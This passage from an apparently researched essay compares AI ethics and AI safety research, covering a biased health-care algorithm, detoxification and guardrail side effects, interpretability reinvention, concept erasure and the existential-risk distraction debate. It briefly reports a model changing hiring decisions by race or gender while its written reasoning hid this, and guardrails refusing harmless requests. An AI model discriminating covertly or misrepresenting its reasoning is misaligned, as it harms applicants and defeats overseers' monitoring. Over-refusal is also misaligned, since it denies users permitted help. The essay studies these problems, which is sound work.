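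Each field could still use the other's work. Safety researchers' attempts to recover "forgotten" material from models could help ethics researchers check whether a company has honoured a deletion request. The 82 ethics papers on curating and documenting datasets could help safety researchers find dangerous material before training, when it is easier to remove.

### One algorithm, two diagnoses

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses, and many use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave every patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically,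 and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment.

The algorithm failed a fairness test because Black and White patients with the same score were not equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Of the patients who qualified automatically, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

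Two standard checks would have missed the problem, because the algorithm did not use race and was good at predicting its training target, the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The equation from research on data shift describes this situation if the risk score replaces Φ(x) and race replaces the environment. The two sides are then nearly equal if y is cost, but far apart if y is illness.

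A safety researcher would say the objective was misspecified. The programme was meant for people who needed care, but the developers used spending as a stand-in for need. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in medicine. A better predictor of cost would therefore have reproduced the bias. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot has the same wrong-objective problem, but this system was already in use across the country.

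To test this diagnosis, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of selected patients | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
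| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share but left it well below the simulated 46.5%, presumably because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm can know in advance, and let only Black patients take the freed places. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

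Diagnosing the problem as a misspecified objective identifies what to fix. It also explains why leaving out race did not help, and it predicts harm to anyone who gets less care than they need, including poor White patients. But every proxy is imperfect, and this one looked fine on average. Only a comparison between racial groups showed how large the error was and whom it harmed.

The fairness diagnosis also holds in a case where the misspecification diagnosis may not. The programme was partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable for that reason. If a hospital cared only about savings, the algorithm's objective would not be misspecified, but the patients it passed over could still justifiably complain that it was unfair.

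### Values attract joint work and robustness doesn't

The 59 bridging papers, which engage with the other field, concentrate on values and governance, and none covers adversarial robustness. Of the disengaged papers, 20.19% cover it. At that rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would too.

Something similar may be true of fairness. Papers in the other three groups mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42–50% against 35%), but less often offer methods for measuring or reducing unfairness (18–25% against 30%). These differences are in the same direction for all three groups, but they are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

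The scoring rules partly explain the zero for robustness. Shared subject matter doesn't count as engagement, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the language model that combining a fairness metric with a robustness technique doesn't count as integration unless the paper treats them as concerns of the two fields and connects them. Engineers seldom write about their work in those terms. The paper by Creager and colleagues would probably count as disengaged, although it applies a method from fairness research to research on generalisation. Ehyaei and colleagues combine robustness and fairness in a single metric, and their paper counts as coexistence. So some researchers connect fairness and robustness technically without discussing what the other field believes.

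### When safeguards conflict

Working separately does more damage when one field's remedy worsens the other's problem. The best-documented case is detoxification, the attempt to stop a language model from producing slurs and abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification techniques to GPT-2, an early language model, and measured its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One technique multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

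The models also handled African-American English badly. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on this dialect as on White-aligned English, and strong detoxification with another technique raised the ratio to almost 400. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the filters' training examples. People who label comments often mistake the dialect for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so a filter learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of abuse. According to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), the same association causes detectors to suppress Black authors' posts more often than other people's.

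An invalid measurement can also misrepresent the conflict. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), an automatic scorer rated a detoxified model's output as much more toxic when the prompt was in African-American English, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects tested. Trusting the scorer would lead a safety team to filter too much and an ethics team to report a difference that the human raters did not find.

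These experiments used old models, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that Google's Gemma-3 gave evasive answers to 5.3% of prompts in African-American English and 4.3% of comparable prompts in the White control condition, a small difference. When the user's race was stated outright, the figures were 28.6% for Black users and 20.0% for White users, so stated identity mattered much more than dialect in this model.

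*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) audited four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All these sentences had already set off at least one training filter, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it flags ordinary text. Human annotators would have kept about 90% of what the systems flagged. But there were only two annotators, both students, and their sample of 500 sentences was chosen to over-represent cases in which the systems disagreed.

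A guardrail can also be both unfair and unsafe. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that specialised guardrails for African languages perform worse than general-purpose models, because they refuse harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Better training data could reduce both errors, and might also reduce many of the problems with toxicity filters.

Other conflicts are harder to remove, such as the one between privacy and robustness. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a trained model, usually by adding noise. *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proved that learning a classifier that is both private and robust takes more examples than learning one that is only private or only robust. The proof covers halfspaces, simple classifiers that separate two classes with a line or flat surface, so it does not automatically extend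 to large neural networks. Where it does apply, a developer with a fixed amount of data has to give up some privacy, robustness or accuracy.

Making a model robust can also weaken privacy. In adversarial training, developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it robust. Duddu and colleagues report that this makes it easier for an attacker to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which matters if the data came from a clinic or a dating app. They suspect that overfitting and memorisation explain many such side effects. From this idea they predicted two interactions that nobody had studied, and confirmed both by experiment. Models tend to memorise unusual records, so members of small groups may be the most exposed.

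Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact. Only about four of their 163 engaged papers deal with the subject. The survey by Duddu and colleagues is one such study, but it concentrates on classifiers. A version for language models would have to cover toxicity filters, guardrails and alignment training, and record which users each one disadvantages.

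### What would prove that an overlap was missed?

To prove that one field missed something, a researcher would have to show that both fields faced essentially the same problem, that one already had a solution, and that this solution works better, by the other field's own standards, than what the other field was using. A shared topic or a missing citation is not enough. The bird experiment meets most of these conditions. Creager and colleagues took an idea from fairness research and gained 18 points on a test that generalisation researchers already used. But they published the work in 2020 and others built on it, so at least some researchers found this overlap.

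None of the 45 references in the main article on the health-care algorithm is to AI alignment research, but the omission did no obvious harm. Obermeyer and colleagues still recognised the faulty objective, with help from research on how data scientists turn vague goals into measurable ones, and their fix removed most of the bias. Reading about reward hacking might have led the manufacturer to check its proxy measure before millions of patients depended on it, but this is a guess.

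The two fields may be right to ask different questions about unlearning. If deleting a person's record and removing a dangerous ability require different tests, a method that succeeds at one and fails at the other is not evidence that anyone neglected the literature.

In a fair test, researchers would choose the pairs of problems before knowing which methods would transfer. They would then apply each field's best method to the other field's problem and publish both the failures and the successes, because a search through thousands of papers will always turn up one impressive match. Data shift would be a good place to start. The two collections contain 78 papers on fairness under shift and 217 on generalisation, and Creager and colleagues have already worked out which methods correspond.

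## Methods found twice in interpretability research

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, is the best-documented case of a community linked to AI safety repeating work that other researchers had already done. Those researchers mostly worked on language processing, not AI ethics, so the case is a close parallel to the divide between ethics and safety but not direct proof of it. However, at least one of the methods has roots in fairness research.

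### Two groups studying the same models

*Mechanistic?* by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) is the fullest history of the dispute. Both had published in the academic tradition they describe, so they write as participants, though they discussed it with leading people on the other side.

Academics were publishing analyses of what neural language models learn about grammar by 2016. They started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL, the main language-processing conference, gave the subject its own track in 2020. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at ACL and its sister conference EMNLP in 2020, and 160 in 2023. In their citation graph of 185,384 papers, most citations to this research came from outside the subfield. So the academic work was not obscure, at least within language processing.

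The other group began with image models. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classification. Many researchers had come to distrust those maps. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, but when he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, academics were already doing something similar there.

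Many of the people who followed Olah came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Often they joined because they thought understanding language models could reduce existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many academics didn't know this community existed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest its members may have mistaken the academics' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

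Searching an academic database would not have helped much. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960. Databases don't list forum posts, and many relevant papers don't use the word "mechanistic".

The word "mechanistic" became hard to define. In its strictest sense, it describes research that identifies causes inside a network, usually by changing something there and watching the output. Other people use it for any study of a model's internals, or for interpretability in general. It can also mean work by people from Olah's community. Neel Nanda, a prominent member, wrote a popular guide in 2022 that distinguished the field partly by its "culture" and "research taste".

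### What the critics said was old

The mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences around 2023, and language-processing researchers complained on social media that they had seen much of the work before. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called one paper important but objected that it ignored "a large body of work on these topics from the past 5 years".

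The table gives examples from Saphra and Wiegreffe of related work on each side.

| Method | What researchers do | Earlier academic work | Later mechanistic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal activity | From 2016 | 2023–2024 |
| Neuron analysis | Look for single units that respond to one concept | From 2017 | From 2020 |
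| Sparse coding | Re-express internal activity as a few active features out of many | From 2018 | From 2023 |
| Steering | Add a vector to internal activity to change what the model writes | 2022 | 2023 |

Activation patching is a clearer case of misplaced credit. To use it, researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes. Nanda's guide attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use in neural networks to two papers from 2020. One of these studied gender bias in language models, so a standard tool of interpretability research linked to AI safety was partly developed to investigate a fairness problem.

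The dates alone don't prove that anyone wasted effort, and the two steering papers are only about a year apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by their lead authors' background and contacts, and did not count how many papers repeated earlier results. Some of the mechanistic work was new. Academics had already described individual attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier words, but Olah's colleagues explained how heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA.

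### Removing a direction

Interpretability matters to fairness researchers because bias can be visible inside a model. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in language processing, and 72% called interpretability very important for work on bias. One method from research on bias can be traced into current research on language models.

This history starts with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding learned from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". The team automatically generated 150 such analogies and had ten people judge each one. For 29 of them, at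 least five of the ten judges saw a gender stereotype.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for a gender direction. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found the direction that best accounted for the ten differences. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist", they removed whatever part of the vector lay along that direction. If x is the word's vector and v is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, the new vector is

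x' = x − (x·v)v.

If x = (2, 1) and the gender direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), then x extends x·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units along v. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6). Since x'·v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, x' has no component along v.

The method used by Bolukbasi and colleagues lets words like "queen" keep their gender associations. A further step makes words like "babysit" equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". Bolukbasi and colleagues mention that Schmidt had independently proposed removing gender dimensions from embeddings. So researchers working on the same bias had already found versions of this method separately, even though no dispute about existential risk divided them.

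Later researchers working on concept erasure wanted to guarantee that no linear classifier could recover a protected attribute, such as gender, from the edited vectors. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues repeatedly trained a new classifier to find what remained of the attribute, then removed the directions it used. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues showed that no linear classifier can recover the attribute if both groups have the same average vector.

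In the example above, suppose (2, 1) is the average vector for texts about men and (0.8, −0.6) is the average for texts about women. The averages differ by (1.2, 1.6), which is 2v. Removing v moves the men's average to (0.8, −0.6) and leaves the women's where it was, so the two averages are the same. No linear classifier can then do better on these texts than giving the same answer every time, although a more complicated classifier might.

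In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied a variant of the method to language models that screen job applicants. Karvonen was an independent researcher and Marks worked at Anthropic. They gave the models résumés that were identical except for signals of race or gender, and told them not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple tests. But when the prompt included real details about the employer or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

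Their edit moves every vector to the midpoint between the two groups instead of to zero:

x' = x − (x·v − b)v,

where b is halfway between the groups' average positions along v. In the example those positions are 2 and 0, so b = 1 and both averages move to (1.4, 0.2). Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. In a real model, zero may be far from both groups.

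The edit reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1 point. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit also helped when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni group, even though the researchers had found the race direction using different data.

Karvonen and Marks also tested safety researchers' technique of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so anyone relying on this technique would have missed the discrimination.

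Concept erasure also helps identify a limit of their method. Before the edit, they rescale each component of the direction by how much it normally varies. This can tilt the direction away from the difference between the group averages, so the averages may still differ after the edit and the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer applies. That may not matter, since they wanted to equalise decisions, not delete every trace of race and gender.

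### Who cites the earlier work

Belinkov addressed his complaint about five years of ignored research to Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks. It was evidently about *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), which introduces methods for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty inside language models. The paper includes the projection formula without a citation. It cites the 2016 debiasing paper only for the finding that embeddings reflect gender bias, and lists five papers on concept erasure among related work.

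A missing citation for the formula is weak evidence, because projection is standard linear algebra. A claim to novelty by Zou and colleagues is stronger evidence. They wrote that their view of networks, which focuses on representations rather than individual neurons, "currently has no analogue in machine learning", although language-processing researchers had been studying representations for years. An early version of their reference list also lacked papers on probing by Belinkov, by Elazar and colleagues, and by Alain and Bengio. These papers appear in a version from March 2025, and the complaint may have led to their addition.

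Karvonen and Marks give earlier work more credit. They describe the work of Ravfogel and Belrose, say their own technique has a direct conceptual link to it, and thank Belinkov for his advice. But like Zou and colleagues, they cite the 2016 paper for discovering bias, not for its method of removing it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering back to arithmetic on word embeddings but don't cite the 2016 paper. The omission is minor, because their paper is short and doesn't cover debiasing in any detail. Still, it shows how easily researchers can leave fairness work out of this history, even when they are writing about forgotten predecessors. These three papers are too few to estimate how often this happens.

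### What reinvention costs and what it brings

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the split leads to duplicated research and limits what people learn from each other. Nobody has measured how much time or money it wasted. The best evidence of harm is that researchers had to relearn old lessons, as happened with probing. A probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the model doesn't use the information. In some early studies, probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Academics responded by using better baselines and by intervening in the model to check whether the information mattered. Newer probes and sparse autoencoders, the current form of sparse coding, have attracted the same criticism and advice.

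Reading earlier work can prevent this. Nguyen and Tan had found that erasing race-related directions removed about half of a model's bias but generalised poorly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks knew of this result, so they found their directions in one dataset and tested them on another.

A finding is more believable if two groups reach it without contact, using different data, and this is the usual argument for reinvention. But inventing the same method twice does not confirm any particular result, and both groups may make the same mistake, as they did with probes. Researchers can also replicate a study after reading it. Independence is most useful when the second group might otherwise copy the first group's errors.

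Some of the apparent repetition was adaptation. Concept-erasure researchers mostly designed their methods for word embeddings and for models that summarise a text in one vector. The methods needed detailed labels, which often don't exist for modern chatbots. Researchers now commonly find a concept's direction by comparing the model's average activity on two contrasting sets of examples, which requires much less labelling.

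The mechanistic community also brought students and money, including millions in grants from effective altruist charities. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that academics started to call their own work mechanistic because students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients. They credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They are probably right about students, but the number of papers at ACL and EMNLP had already grown by 78% between 2020 and 2023, when most mechanistic research was still on forums.

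Two separate literatures can also form without a dispute about existential risk. Reward models, which are used to train a model, and evaluation metrics, which are used to measure quality, both score text that a model has written. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) analysed citations and found that papers on reward models mostly cite each other. Researchers in the two areas have also built separate benchmarks for these scoring tools. Ordinary specialisation might therefore explain part of the split in interpretability too.

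### Relations in 2025 and 2026

The two interpretability groups now work together much more. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that the clash led to a productive dialogue. They offer no measurements, but events at the academic workshop, BlackboxNLP, support them. In 2025 Belinkov helped to run a competition there that compared methods for finding circuits, the groups of components responsible for a behaviour. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues built it on an existing benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) also include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

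Mechanistic research now also appears at the main ACL conference. Its researchers once avoided the conference, partly because of an ACL policy on preprints that has since changed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026), a paper at the conference, calls for continuous, collaborative reviewing of work in the field.

The best sign of reconciliation is a long survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Fazl Barez, who helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024, wrote it with Wu, Saphra and other colleagues. They begin their history with work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in the 1980s, decades before the term existed, and acknowledge that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of sparse coding. They also discuss the old criticisms of probing at length. However, the survey's co-authors had already chosen to cooperate,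 and nobody appears to have measured whether the two groups now cite each other more in their ordinary papers.

The label "mechanistic" may have spread further than any new method. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research on syntactic knowledge in language models, including 140 papers classed as mechanistic. The two most common approaches in those papers were probing and testing a model's behaviour without examining its internals, both of which predate the mechanistic community.

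The two interpretability groups were studying the same models with similar tools, and the overlap in their work was easy to see once they shared conferences. AI ethics and AI safety may not come together as easily, because researchers in the two fields often ask different questions about a system.

Safety researchers also disagree among themselves about mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in it "misguided", and Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned in 2024 that the alignment community might lose interest, and that many mechanistic researchers and some of the funding might then go elsewhere. They thought other researchers would probably continue the work.

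## Whether talk of existential risk crowds out present harms

In experiments, people who read about extinction did not become less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. People can worry about several problems at once, but a regulator's staff have limited time, so the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is most plausible for institutions. Nobody has properly measured whether such talk diverts staff, money or legislative time from work on those harms.

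### The argument in premises

The argument spread in 2023, when scientists and company executives began to warn publicly of extinction. That May, the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* argued that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI affects today. Nature's June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, gave two main reasons for shifting the discussion. First, the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Second, it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, said that letters from industry leaders were in effect determining who counts as an expert.

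Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned articles like these into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
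   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains this better. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also have great influence, even though they usually play risks down. Google took an image generator offline after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures, so companies still worry about present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes, a present harm, but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

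Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider this useless. Risto Uuk, a co-author, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

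The example of Newsom is weaker evidence against the distraction argument than it looks. California's legislators spent time debating and passing the bill on catastrophic risk before he vetoed it, and the distraction argument is partly about legislators' time.

The formal version of the argument also omits a necessary premise, that the attention given to existential risk would otherwise have gone to present harms. If a newspaper runs a story about extinction instead of one about a new phone, people harmed by biased software have lost nothing. The usual rebuttal has the same gap. Evidence that politicians still deal with deepfakes doesn't refute the argument, because they might have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

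### Price's reply to Nature

Taking attention from present harms is a mistake only if those harms deserved it more. Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price (2023) developed the reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Huw Price is a philosopher and former academic director of two research centres at Cambridge, one of them devoted to existential risk.

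Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a much stricter limit based on commercial flying, where he estimates one serious accident per 10 million flights.

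Wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one, so anyone who wants to set the risk aside has the heavier burden of proof and needs very strong evidence. Price thinks Nature had no such evidence, and he calls its dismissiveness "little short of reckless". He does not say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. One objection is that this principle would force people to take any sufficiently horrible story seriously. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

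Price's principle is a good reason not to dismiss a risk merely because it is speculative, but it isn't enough to decide how a government should divide a budget. The right division depends on what an extra pound or hour spent on each risk would achieve. Another inspector of hiring software might prevent a roughly predictable amount of discrimination, but it is very hard to estimate how much another safety researcher would lower the chance of extinction. Price grants that resources are finite and recommends that one inclusive community work on both kinds of risk. This would reduce duplication, but the government would still have to divide the budget.

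Price also doesn't answer Nature's first complaint. His asymmetry depends on false alarms doing little harm, but if warnings about all-powerful AI speed up an arms race, as Nature suggests, a false alarm could itself contribute to a catastrophe. Neither Nature nor Price offers much evidence on whether warnings speed up an arms race.

### What people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments that provide the best test of whether talk of existential risk distracts individuals from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3.

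Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

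Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI is capable of causing them, how likely they are within ten years, and how big their impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of present harms should fall at the same time.

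| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-values account for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested across the three studies. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance.

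The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a slight rise. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall among the Americans in Study 3 was probably small. But the two results differ by more than chance usually explains, even allowing for −0.42 being the most extreme of many results. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone could check this by analysing the two countries separately.

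Participants were also more worried about present harms than existential ones to begin with. They rated AI as more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them. Oddly, they rated the impact of both about the same. Perhaps the ten-point scale left no room above "very bad", or perhaps many participants weren't picturing everyone dying.

The experiments measured reactions to five headlines on one occasion, which is very different from years of news coverage. The rating scales also let people give everything a high score. Some participants ranked outcomes, which forces a choice, or could sign a petition, but the article's main results cover only the ratings. Hoes's statement in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more careful than the article's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"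 come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Worry and attention

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people who worry more about one threat worry less about others. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested this idea using the arrival of COVID-19. As people's attention to the pandemic rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about climate change did not. They concluded that attention to threats may be finite, but found only limited evidence that worry is. The question remains open, and *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* revisited it with nearly 24 million posts.

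Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry than to attention, so their result fits the pandemic findings but doesn't show whether extinction stories push other AI stories out of the news.

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a late-2023 analysis of public indicators, which provides some early evidence on attention. After that spring's warnings about existential risk, Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before, and the foundations that support ethics groups kept making grants. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk was linked with less interest in copyright, but there was no clear effect for most topics. The analyst worked in AI governance, closer to the safety side, and described each indicator as weak on its own.

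These indicators covered only a few months. Interest in all AI topics was growing after the release of ChatGPT, so searches for algorithmic bias could have risen even if talk of existential risk drew some attention away from it. The indicators still count against the more dramatic prediction that ethics researchers would lose their audience and their funding at once.

### What the news covers

Later studies show that extinction is a small part of news coverage of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories.

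| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as mentioned existential risk. The percentages are approximate because the language model's category labels often differed from the human coders' labels and because the sample leaves out most paywalled articles.

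The same researchers' *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) shows how misleading such categories can be. They looked at six countries and found that 20.0% of American articles covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. In right-leaning outlets these articles were often about AI destroying humanity, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. Right-leaning outlets also covered discrimination and toxicity the most, in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% in left-leaning ones, but much of their concern was that AI is biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turn down applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a face-recognition error. A count of articles about bias therefore includes many that a fairness researcher would not consider to be about the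 same problem.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American newspapers, also found that their coverage of AI emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

A small share of coverage for extinction makes large-scale crowding out less likely, but doesn't rule it out. A growing share wouldn't prove it either. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI harms in one year, 90 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 210 of them about present harms. The share about present harms falls from 90% to 70%, but the number of articles about them more than doubles. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive comparatively less coverage over time. Coverage of those themes may be shrinking, or growing more slowly than coverage of the rest.

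Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that total AI coverage surged in 2025 and then stayed at around 10% of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets until June 2026. Climate change had about 2%. If AI stories are displacing anything, it could as easily be climate change or some other subject as algorithmic bias.

### Which warnings move people

Campaigners want to know which dangers get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This forced people to choose, unlike the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

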